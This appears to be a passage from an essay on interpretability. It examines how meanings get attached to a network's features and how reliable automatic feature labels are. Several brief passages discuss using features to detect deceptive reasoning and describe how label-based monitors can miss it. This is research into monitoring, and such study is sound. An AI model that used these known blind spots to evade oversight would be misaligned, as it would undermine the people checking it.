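People could also adopt the system's concept by introducing a new word, "gloobish". Defining it as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes" would teach us nothing, just as defining "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean would bring us no closer to understanding Greek. It would be better if "gloobish" simply stood for the property, as Lucy's "Peano" stands for Peano. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer in that way to a system that may not know anything.

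Cappelen and Dever also raise the possibility that facts of an unfamiliar kind give an AI system's states their content. There has to be some limit on which facts could do this. If Alex claims that the arrangement of quartz crystals in his pet rock means that it's snowing, he hasn't discovered a new kind of meaning. Cappelen and Dever's test is whether the proposed facts could serve the purposes that contents serve for us, such as explaining actions and showing when they are reasonable. They point out that the answer has practical consequences, since a rule that forbids an AI system to injure people is useless if the system has no concept of injury or anything close to one.

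### Content that matches across minds

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, also start from the problem of translating a network's concepts into human ones. They complain that linguists' work on semantics leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by "semantics". When a commenter objected, Wentworth replied that the core problem was using model theory as a foundation, because it "explicitly ignores the real world".

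This is too strong as a description of model-theoretic semantics. As Glanzberg pointed out, textbooks do pair "Ann" with Ann herself, though they don't explain why. Later in the same exchange, Wentworth said his complaint was more about structuralism, by which he seems to have meant theories that explain meaning only by relations between words. He made the same complaint about computational methods that extract meanings from a collection of texts. The narrower complaint is a good one, and the permutation result supports it.

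In Wentworth and Lorell's own proposal, the meaning of a word is mental content in one person that can correspond to mental content in another. Suppose Carol tells Alice and Bob that a fox jumped. Something in each listener's head turns the sentence into values for variables in that listener's picture of the world. For Alice and Bob to understand the sentence in the same way, her variables have to correspond to his, even though their brains differ.

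A child must also be able to attach the content to a word after a few examples. If a child sees an image made up of a million bits, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort such images into two groups. Picking out one of these ways would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a tiny fraction of these groupings can be word meanings. A commenter replied that there could be a great many possible meanings as long as children and adults found the same few likely, and Wentworth largely accepted this.

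They illustrate the matching with clusters. Suppose Alice and Bob each sort items into clusters, using several measurements of each item. A theorem from their earlier work implies that Alice's clusters correspond to Bob's if three conditions hold:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new items.
- Within each cluster, the measurements are independent of one another.
- One can tell which cluster an item belongs to while ignoring any one measurement.

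Wentworth and Lorell tried this on about 150 irises with four measurements each. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Without other information, the uncertainty about a flower's cluster was about 1.57 bits. According to the theorem, someone who knew a flower's cluster in the second run should have at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the first, and at most 0.444 bits the other way round. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions.

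This is encouraging but limited. The two runs didn't make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to correct for that. Two runs of one program on the same four measurements are also much more alike than a person and a language model. Wentworth and Lorell sketch how to extend the method to objects like teacups, where nouns would stand for clusters of shapes and verbs for clusters of movements, but they admit the sketch has gaps.

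Matching two minds doesn't connect either of them with the world, for the same reason that matching English with German doesn't. The example involves flowers only because both runs used measurements of real flowers. Oscar and his double would also match perfectly, so on this proposal "water" has the same meaning on both planets. Anyone who shares Putnam's judgement will say that the proposal describes what people have in common when they understand each other, and that reference is something more than that.

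Steven Byrnes, another commenter, doubted that anyone could describe these shared variables without describing how human brains learn. He argued that "behind" implies a viewer, "contaminate" implies somebody with preferences, and "butterfingers" depends on an analogy that another kind of mind might never draw. Wentworth accepted much of this for words that involve values or analogies, but less for words like "behind".

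A commenter also objected that interpreters might find a translation into human concepts that does very well by some measure and still misses deceptive reasoning in the network. The commenter wanted any content that interpreters couldn't translate to count as a failure. Wentworth agreed that networks may well have such content, but thought it would be easier to understand human concepts first. That may be the right order for research, but the commenter's standard is better for judging whether a network is safe.

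### Optimised for accuracy

Demski (2023), in *Teleosemantics!*, thinks that purpose connects symbols with the world, and that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Mutual information is symmetric ($I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$), so Paris and a map of Paris carry the same amount of information about each other. But the map is about the city, and not the other way round, because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city.

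Demski doesn't think a good fit is enough to fix reference. Things can fit one another by accident, and false beliefs fit badly with what they are about. A blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London may have a detailed and entirely mistaken idea of the streets around him. If his thoughts were about whatever they fitted best, they might be true thoughts about London.

Lies are harder for Demski to explain. A liar chooses his words to create a belief that he doesn't share, so he hasn't optimised them for accuracy. On the simplest version of the theory, his words therefore wouldn't have their ordinary meaning. Demski answers that a linguistic community maintains the meanings of its words, partly by exposing lies and correcting misuse. Likewise, if training favoured a chatbot's answer because human raters liked it and not because it was true, the words in that answer could still have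 the meanings that the community maintains.

A feature has no community to maintain its meaning. If Demski is right, the content of the "deception" feature depends on what training optimised it to reflect, which the interpreter can't determine from the four texts. If deception and talk of deception had always appeared together in the training texts, training could not have favoured one over the other, and the feature would be in the same position as the frog's detector. If one appeared without the other often enough to affect the network's predictions, the feature may represent one rather than the other, and the interpreter should test it on texts that contain only one, such as a story in which someone lies and nobody mentions it.

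## What vectors can encode and what text can teach

Model-theoretic semantics uses objects, sets and functions, while a network computes with lists of numbers. Vectors and matrices can still represent all the values in a finite structure exactly, including intensions. Whether a network could learn these values from text is a harder question, and proofs and experiments on it have produced mixed results.

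### Objects, predicates and worlds as vectors

Quigley (2026), in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*, gives a general method for turning intensions into linear algebra. To see how it works, take a dog, a hen and a jellyfish, and two worlds. The hen has a kidney at $w_1$ but not at $w_2$. Each animal gets a basis vector, a list with a single 1 in it, and so does each truth value:

- dog = $(1,0,0)$, hen = $(0,1,0)$, jellyfish = $(0,0,1)$
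- true = $(1,0)$, false = $(0,1)$

A predicate becomes a matrix with one column for each animal, and the column holds the truth value that the predicate has for that animal. "Has a kidney" needs one matrix for each world:

$$K_{w_1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{w_2} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by an animal's vector picks out that animal's column. For the hen, $K_{w_1}$ gives $(1,0)$, which represents true, and $K_{w_2}$ gives $(0,1)$, which represents false.

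The worlds get basis vectors as well, $(1,0)$ for $w_1$ and $(0,1)$ for $w_2$. The intension of "has a kidney" is then the linear operator that turns the first vector into $K_{w_1}$ and the second into $K_{w_2}$:

$$\mathbf{K}(a,b) = aK_{w_1} + bK_{w_2}$$

"Has a heart" applies to the dog and the hen at both worlds, so its operator gives the matrix $K_{w_1}$ at both. The two operators agree at $w_1$ and differ at $w_2$, as the intensions do. Quigley proves that different functions always get different operators, so the encoding preserves every difference between intensions.

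Much of the rest of the language is just as simple. Applying a predicate to an object is multiplication. "Not" is a matrix that swaps the two entries of a truth value. "And" takes two truth values and is linear in each.

### Accumulate, then decide

"Necessarily" doesn't fit this pattern. With two worlds there are four propositions, which differ in where they are true. Each is a matrix with one column for each world:

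$$P_{\text{neither}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two matrices add up to a matrix of four 1s, and so do the last two. A linear map preserves sums, so its outputs for each pair must add up to the same total. But if both worlds count as possible, "necessarily" should give true for $P_{\text{both}}$ and false for the other three. The first pair's total would then be $(0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)$ and the second pair's $(0,1) + (0,1) = (0,2)$, so no linear map can compute "necessarily". No linear map can compute "possibly" either, because the second pair's total would be $(2,0)$ while the first pair's would still be $(1,1)$.

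Quigley shows that, over a finite domain, a yes-or-no question about a set is linear only if its answer never varies or it asks whether one particular thing is in the set (or is not in it). "Is the hen in the set?" is therefore linear, but "every", "some", "no", "most" and "exactly two" are not, as long as they range over at least two things. Similarly, "at the next moment" is linear because it depends on a single time, while "always" is not.

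The result also covers belief. On Hintikka's theory, Ann believes whatever is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. "Ann believes that" is therefore linear only if there is only one such world, which would require Ann to have an opinion on every question.

The operations that fail still have a simple form, which Quigley describes as a linear accumulation followed by a decision. Take three worlds, and suppose that $w_2$ and $w_3$ are possible from the standpoint of $w_1$, that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are possible from $w_2$, and that only $w_3$ is possible from $w_3$. The matrix $A$ records this, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $w_j$ is possible from $w_i$. Suppose a proposition is true at $w_1$ and $w_2$ only, so that its list of truth values is $v = (1,1,0)$:

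$$Av = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the accumulation step, each entry counts the worlds that are possible from a given world and at which the proposition is true. The decision step compares these counts with the total number of worlds possible from each world, $(2,2,1)$. The proposition is necessary only at $w_2$, where the two numbers match, and possible at $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the count is at least 1.

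Other words need a different decision. "Most" compares the number of cases where something is true with the number where it is false. "Probably" can work the same way if probabilities replace the counts and the threshold is one half. A well-known side effect of such thresholds is that two claims can each pass while their conjunction fails. Suppose three worlds are equally likely and the threshold is two thirds. A claim that is false only at the first world passes, and so does a claim that is false only at the second. Their conjunction is true only at the third world, so its probability is one third and it fails.

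A network can make decisions of this kind because it applies nonlinear functions between its linear steps. If $n$ worlds are possible and a proposition is true at $c$ of them, then $\text{ReLU}(c - n + 1)$ is 1 when $c = n$ and 0 otherwise, which matches the truth condition for "necessarily".

A linear probe adds up weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. If a network's activations encoded only which animals have hearts, a researcher could still train a probe to report correctly whether *every* animal has one, because the probe itself would compute the answer. "Exactly one of these two animals has a heart" is a better test, since no single threshold on a weighted sum can separate one heart from both none and two. If a linear probe could read that from the activations, the network must have computed part of the answer.

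### What the encoding leaves open

Quigley's second encoding makes every function linear, including "necessarily", by giving each predicate its own basis vector instead of a matrix. With 100 objects there are $2^{100}$ possible extensions, so this encoding needs about $10^{30}$ dimensions, whereas the matrix for a predicate has 200 entries. It is also little more than a lookup table, in which two predicates that match on 99 of the 100 objects are as far apart as two that match on none. Vectors can encode any table, so the fact that they can encode a semantic theory is not very informative. The result about which operations stay linear in a compact encoding is more useful.

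The construction also starts from a structure that someone has already specified. *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics* (Quigley, 2024) presented an earlier version, without worlds, as a bridge between formal semantics and distributional semantics, which derives a word's vector from the contexts in which people use it. That claimed too much, because the construction uses no facts about how people use words. The 2026 paper more carefully calls the encoding "compatible with, and distinct from" learned word vectors.

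Learned vectors usually have fewer dimensions than there are objects, so whether they can represent the same predicates exactly depends on their geometry. Suppose the three animals share two dimensions, with the dog at $(1,0)$, the hen at $(0,1)$ and the jellyfish at $(-1,-1)$. A linear map that sends both the dog and the hen to $(1,0)$, or true, must send the jellyfish to $(-2,0)$, which is not a truth value. But adding each animal's two coordinates gives 1, 1 and −2, and a threshold at zero separates the animals with hearts from the one without. Such a decision step can compensate for missing dimensions, which is partly why superposition is workable.

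The permutation argument also applies to vectors, because the multiplications give the same results whether $(1,0,0)$ stands for a dog or a sponge. The encoding also assigns the same operator to words with the same intension, such as "triangular" and "trilateral". Quigley leaves a finer encoding to others.

### Learning values from assertions

Networks learn from text, without anyone giving them a structure. Bender and Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a learner that had read all the Java code on GitHub but had never seen a program run, and argued that it would not know what the programs do.

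But code often includes tests. A programmer may set x to 3 and then write a line asserting that x equals 3. Programmers write assertions they expect to hold, so the text contains evidence about the values of expressions. Sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence in ordinary language, because people say true things more often than not.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, ask how much a learner could get from such evidence at best. They suppose that it can pick any two expressions and any context, meaning the text before and after them, and find out whether the two have the same value there. The task has two stages:

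1. A first program receives an expression, asks finitely many questions of this kind, and outputs a representation of the expression.
2. A second program receives the representations of two expressions, along with a context. It can't ask anything, and it must determine whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

If one pair of programs always succeeds for every language in some class, Merrill and colleagues say that the class can be emulated.

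Their positive result concerns languages that are *strongly transparent*, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" is always 8. Python is not transparent, because the value of "x" depends on what the program did earlier. For transparent languages, the following procedure works:

1. List every possible string, with shorter ones first.
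2. Go down the list, asking whether each string has the same value as the given expression when both stand alone.
3. At the first yes, stop and output that string's place in the list. The search always ends, because the expression itself is on the list.

Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value standing alone. For example, "2+2", "1+3" and "4" all get the number assigned to "4". Because the language is transparent, expressions that match when they stand alone match everywhere, so the second program only has to compare two numbers. Merrill and colleagues extend the proof to other relations, such as entailment, although the representations become exponentially larger.

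The procedure sorts expressions into groups with the same value, but it doesn't reveal what those values are. If we exchanged the numbers 4 and 5 throughout the semantics of the language, every question would get the same answer as before. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is a matter of which objects words stand for, text alone cannot reveal it. They test only the further claim that a learner can't reproduce the relations between meanings either.

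### A number that no learner can find

Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. The proof uses a class of languages made of short Python programs. Each language has a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. A program sets a number $n$, defines a function `leq()` that returns whether $n < M$, and prints the result. A matching program prints `True` instead. The task is to determine for which values of $n$ `leq()` and `True` have the same value.

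Suppose $M$ is infinite, so they always do. The learner can ask only finitely many questions. Say the largest $n$ it asked about was 1,000. In the language where $M$ is 1,001, those questions have the same answers, so the first program outputs the same representations. But when $n$ is 1,001, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second. The second program has the same inputs in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them.

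The proof is valid, but it has less to do with the limits of text than its use in this debate suggests. Someone who could run the programs would be no better off. After trying every $n$ up to 1,000 and seeing "True" each time, she still wouldn't know whether $M$ was 1,001 or infinite. The learner fails because finite evidence is compatible with infinitely many hypotheses, and because the definition of emulation allows no errors for any $n$, however large. If $n$ could not exceed a million, the learner could learn all it needed in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range.

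Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They expect English to be harder to learn than their programs, but allow that ordinary text may carry useful information besides assertions.

An appendix brings in possible worlds. In one version, a single author treats two sentences as equivalent only if they agree in every world she considers possible. Merrill and colleagues argue that both of their results carry over, but they count a sentence as true overall only if it is true in every world, and then wrongly assume that sentences with the same overall value agree in each world. A sentence true only at $w_1$ and a sentence true only at $w_2$ are both false overall, yet they agree at neither world. The positive result is easy to repair by taking a sentence's value to be its whole intension. The procedure for transparent languages then works as before.

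In the other version, many authors write the text, each with a different picture of the world, and two sentences count as equivalent if at least one author would say so. Even infinitely many assertions then don't determine which sentences are true in some author's world, because the answer is yes whenever one author agrees, even if all the others disagree. Developers collect a similar mixture of texts from the web, but that mixture also shows how *often* people say something, which the yes-or-no answers leave out.

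### Training networks on a language of logic

The positive theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will succeed, because ordinary training doesn't let a network's questions be chosen. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested ordinary training on an artificial language whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not". Sentences averaged about 49 symbols.

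They trained two networks from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One learned to predict the next symbol, as GPT-2 does, and the other to fill in hidden symbols, as RoBERTa does. The training text consisted of equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No equation had a bare T or F on one side, so the text never paired a sentence with its truth value.

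Wu and colleagues then froze the networks and trained probes to predict whether two new sentences had the same truth value. A simple probe used one summary vector for each sentence, while a richer one could combine the vectors of all the symbols in each sentence. A third test used no probe. The network had to complete an equation such as "*sentence* = (T and __)", where the blank should contain the sentence's truth value.

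They repeated all of this with a second language that had the same sentences but was not transparent. In it, "(not T)" also changes the meaning of any T in the expression joined to it. For example, "(not T) or T" is true in the first language but false in the second, because the last T means F. The percentages below are average accuracies, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Next-symbol network | Fill-in network |
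|---|---|---|
| Transparent, simple probe | 98.8 | 50.1 |
| Transparent, richer probe | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Transparent, no probe | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Not transparent, simple probe | 79.9 | 49.5 |
| Not transparent, richer probe | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Not transparent, no probe | 91.1 | 50.4 |

The first three rows are good evidence that a network can learn to evaluate expressions from text alone, at least for a language this simple. The task was harder without transparency. The fill-in network fell to chance, while the next-symbol network still did fairly well but less consistently. Its score of 82.5 is an average over five training runs of the probe, one of which got stuck at about 50%.

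Success also depended on whether the training text included trivial equations such as *a = a*. When Wu and colleagues included only equations of the form *a = b*, the simple probe on the next-symbol network scored 50.5%. Adding the reversed equations, *b = a*, made no difference. Adding *a = a* and *b = b* raised the score to 92.7%, and including all four forms raised it to 98.8%. The network apparently needed the trivial equations to learn how "=" works. As Wu and colleagues point out, English texts contain few sentences like "Corgis are corgis", so they don't provide this help systematically.

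### Opaque contexts in English

Wu and colleagues prove that a language with opaque contexts cannot be strongly transparent. Suppose every expression had the same value in all contexts, and the value of a sentence depended only on the values of its parts. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same value when they stand alone, so they would also have the same value after "Lois Lane believes". Then "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" would have the same truth conditions, but they don't.

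The proof assumes that the value of a name standing alone is its bearer. If names had more finely distinguished values, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" could differ in value in every context and the language would stay transparent. But that would not help a learner much, because a learner can infer from the assertion "Clark Kent is Superman" that the two names have the same bearer, but not whether they share the finer value.

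Wu and colleagues tested whether networks trained on English represent opacity, using the largest versions of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT, a fill-in network (340 million). They paired names with descriptions of the same thing, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only the pairs that the network could complete. They put each pair into two kinds of sentence. In the first kind, the two versions count as equivalent, as with "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos". In the second kind, "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space.

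A probe that received both sentences classified every test pair correctly for both networks. But in this data, a pair was non-equivalent exactly when it contained a verb like "wants", so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the verb.

Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and varied either the language or the person. Every sentence contained both kinds of verb, and the right answer depended only on where the change occurred. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. The probes mostly chose "equivalent". For GPT-2, they correctly classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 15.5% of the others.

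A second test compared sentence vectors directly, without a probe. If a network represented opacity, the vectors for two equivalent sentences should be closer together than the vectors for two non-equivalent ones. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in either network ($p = 0.64$ for GPT-2 and $0.45$ for BERT). When they corrected for a known distortion in BERT's vectors, the non-equivalent pairs were closer.

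Wu and colleagues concluded that the networks could not fully reproduce the meaning of English, but their results with the artificial language are a reason for caution. The simple probe scored 50.1% on a fill-in network that could evaluate sentences with 95.4% accuracy when it completed the equations itself. The English experiment also used one summary vector for each sentence, so the networks may have held information that the probe missed. The labels are debatable too. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can mean that she wants to meet a certain man who was in fact the first person in space, and on that reading replacing the description with his name changes nothing. Wu and colleagues concede that people without training would probably call many of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent.

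The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because both networks are small and old by current standards. Developers have since trained much larger language models to answer questions, so one can test how they handle opaque contexts by asking them. An invented story makes a better test than Superman, because a network could repeat text about Lois Lane from its training data. Suppose Nora finds her neighbour Mr Hale dull and doesn't know that he writes novels as J. P. Crane. A network asked whether Nora believes that J. P. Crane is dull should not infer that she does. If Nora has instead known about the pen name for years, the inference is reasonable. A network that had only learned never to swap names after "believes" would get the first version right and the second wrong.

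## Labelling features by the inputs that activate them

Wu and colleagues could mark their networks' answers because they had designed the artificial language and knew which sentences were true. Researchers interpreting a sparse autoencoder's feature don't know the correct label in advance, so they can only propose one and test how well it predicts which inputs activate the feature. An autoencoder may have a million features, so researchers leave most of this work to language models.

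### From examples to a score

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which goes back to work on neurons by Steven Bills and colleagues in 2023. One language model generates a label from some of the examples that activate a feature. Another uses the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and the score measures how closely these predictions match the real activity.

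How accurate a label seems depends on which texts are used to check it. Suppose a feature labelled "French" is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection, 900 of them French. The label's precision, the share of the feature's active tokens that fit the label, is 90%. But if the collection contains 10,000 French tokens, the recall, the share of French tokens on which the feature is active, is only 9%. An interpreter who reads only activating examples will think the label is nearly perfect, because she never sees the 9,100 French tokens on which the feature is inactive. The feature may represent something narrower, such as French recipes, and if she used it to search for French text, she would miss most of it.

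*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that one of the most common tests has this weakness. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits them, which measures only precision. (The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as a predictor of the neuron and not the neuron as a detector of the concept.) In the paper's example, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. The last column below divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these.

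| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too narrow. Overlap gets all four right. For the "French" feature, the overlap is 900 out of 10,100, or about 9%.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores by deliberately making labels worse and checking whether the score fell. They made a label too narrow by deleting half of its marks at random, or too broad by adding marks where it didn't apply. Only five scores passed both tests, including overlap and ordinary correlation. But correlation failed when the test inputs mixed the most strongly activating examples with random ones, a popular way to save computation.

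### Labels that no such score can separate

A better score helps to rule out labels that are too broad or too narrow. It doesn't help with "heart" and "kidney", and no other score of this type would either. Oikarinen and colleagues found that almost all published scores, however different they look, are calculated from the same two lists. For a sample of inputs $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the first list gives the feature's activations:

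$$a = (a(t_1), \dots, a(t_n))$$

The second records which inputs the label $L$ covers. Let $c_L(t)$ be 1 if $L$ is true of the input $t$, and 0 if it isn't:

$$c_L = (c_L(t_1), \dots, c_L(t_n))$$

The score is some function $S(a, c_L)$. Suppose two labels, $L$ and $M$, cover the same inputs in the sample. Then $c_L(t_i) = c_M(t_i)$ for every $i$, so $c_L$ and $c_M$ are the same list and $S(a, c_L) = S(a, c_M)$.

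The proof assumes only that $S$ depends on the label solely through the list of inputs the label covers. It therefore applies to precision, recall, overlap, correlation and any other score of this type. In the structure with five animals, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" could replace each other in every sentence for the same reason.

Take five texts, one about each animal, and a feature that is active mainly on the first three:

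| Text about | Activation | "Animal with a heart" | "Animal with a kidney" | "Animal that lives in water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the hen | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the trout | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the jellyfish | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the sponge | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.76 |

The score is useful for ruling out "lives in water", but the heart label and the kidney label get the same excellent score, and "vertebrate" would too.

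The labels here describe the animals that the texts are about. "Text that discusses hearts" and "text that discusses kidneys" would be much easier to separate, because a cardiologist's notes fit the first and not the second. The proof applies only to labels that happen to cover the same inputs in the sample. The interpreter may not realise that she has such a pair, because she has thought of only one of them.

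In practice, the language model that makes the predictions guesses from the label and the text, without looking up whether a hen has a kidney. If the text about the dog mentions a racing pulse, the model's guess will probably be higher when the label contains "heart" than when it contains "kidney". The two lists of guesses then differ, and the scores may differ too.

The difference in scores comes from the scorer's associations with the words, so it doesn't avoid the proof's conclusion. Both labels are true of the same texts, and the feature's activations are the same in both comparisons. One could check for the effect of wording by scoring two labels that mean the same thing, such as "animal with a heart" and "animal with a cardiac pump". If they got different scores, nobody would conclude that the feature represents having a heart rather than having a cardiac pump. Williamson had the same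 worry about "vixen" and "female fox". The feature might be more active on texts that mention a pulse. That would be a real fact about it, and the right response would be to write a label that mentions pulses.

### Measuring recall without a label

If a feature is inactive on a text that fits its label, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. To separate these possibilities, Tian and colleagues tested features without using their labels. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature from 2 million tokens of text, showed them to a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) and had it write ten new passages of the same kind. A feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the model's instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were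 too general.

Their main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, excluded rare ones and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, and kept 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

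Tian and colleagues tested whether the language model had written poor imitations. They mixed 62 of the passages that had failed to activate their features with real activating examples and unrelated texts, and had people rate them without knowing which was which. The raters called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, and said the same of 83% of the real ones. One of the researchers helped with the rating, but since it was blind, this is still good evidence that the features were inactive on texts that seemed to match their examples.

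About 6% of the well-labelled features therefore missed at least half of the relevant texts. That may be tolerable for exploring a network, but it is a poor basis for declaring ten thousand messages free of deception. The basis is weaker still because the study excluded nearly four fifths of the features it sampled, and a feature for deception might be one of the rare ones. Larger autoencoders did worse, with average sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

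One known cause is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Training penalises an autoencoder for activating features, so if it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can reduce the penalty by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Everything that activates the mathematics feature is still about mathematics, so a label based on those examples doesn't show that algebra is missing.

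However, high sensitivity doesn't establish what a feature represents. If all 15 passages are about animals that have both a heart and a kidney, good imitations will be about such animals too, so a feature for hearts and a feature for kidneys would both score high on sensitivity.

### One collection, one label

The label researchers give a feature can depend on which texts they use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences included requests to explain the meaning of songs. In a set from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a set from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.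 Researchers who each used a different one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron different labels. Across four collections, the neurons in the study showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences and marked any pattern they saw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons and 27 of the 33 lists for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction are likely to be alike. Different collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little to do with those in another. A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence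 that the network uses that direction to represent anything.

The study used neurons, not the features of a sparse autoencoder, but published autoencoder features have similar problems. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, which anyone can look up with their automatic labels on a website called Neuronpedia. Some labels were good. A feature for regret, mourning and sadness was active on words like "grief" and "sorrow", and one for hypothetical statements was active on "would have". Others were less convincing:

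- A feature with the label "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". It seems to be a feature for the letters "coff".
- One that was supposed to be about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. It wasn't active on the word "coffee" by itself.
- One whose label mentioned climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

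The last of these is the opposite of the "French" feature. Its recall for climate change is almost certainly high, since it is active on nearly everything, but almost none of the tokens that activate it can have anything to do with the climate. A labeller who sees only the examples that activate it most strongly wouldn't notice how many unrelated tokens also activate it.

Ronge and colleagues also found five features in a single layer with labels about coffee. To test whether the labels described real differences, they wrote ten terms to suit each feature, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels did, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list, but only two were. The lists were short and the researchers chose the terms themselves, so this isn't a precise measurement. Still, someone who searched for a coffee feature by name would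 have no good reason to pick one of the five over another.

These are all selected examples, as Ronge and colleagues say, so they don't show how common bad labels are. But they show that a reader can't recognise a bad label just by reading it, since "References to coffee" looks as trustworthy as the label for sadness.

### Features with several concepts

Some features are active on several kinds of text with nothing obvious in common, so any single-concept label for them will have low precision or be very vague. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, propose giving such features several labels. Their method takes about 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations and groups them by similarity into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 passages with the strongest activations in each cluster and writes a label for the cluster.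 An earlier list had described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels as different as "quantities" and "indefinite articles".

To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a text written for the label activates the feature more strongly than a random one, so a useless label should score about 0.5. These are the averages for neurons in GPT-2 XL:

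| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
| One label per neuron, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of the five labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of the five labels | 0.85 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last figure, 0.85, but taking the best of five labels inflates it. With only ten texts per label, scores vary by luck, and the best of five useless labels would score about 0.61 on average. Since 0.85 is well above that, PRISM often finds at least one good label. But a typical PRISM label was no better than the single label it was meant to improve on. For sparse autoencoder features, the averages were 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.43 in Gemma, no better than guessing. This may be partly because PRISM chooses passages by their average activation, while an autoencoder feature may be active on only one or two words of a passage.

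PRISM always produces five clusters, even for a feature with one concept. In that case, the five labels are very similar. For one Gemma feature, they were all about time. Kopf and colleagues use the similarity of the labels to measure how mixed a feature is. In a study with seven people and eight features, human ratings mostly agreed with this measure.

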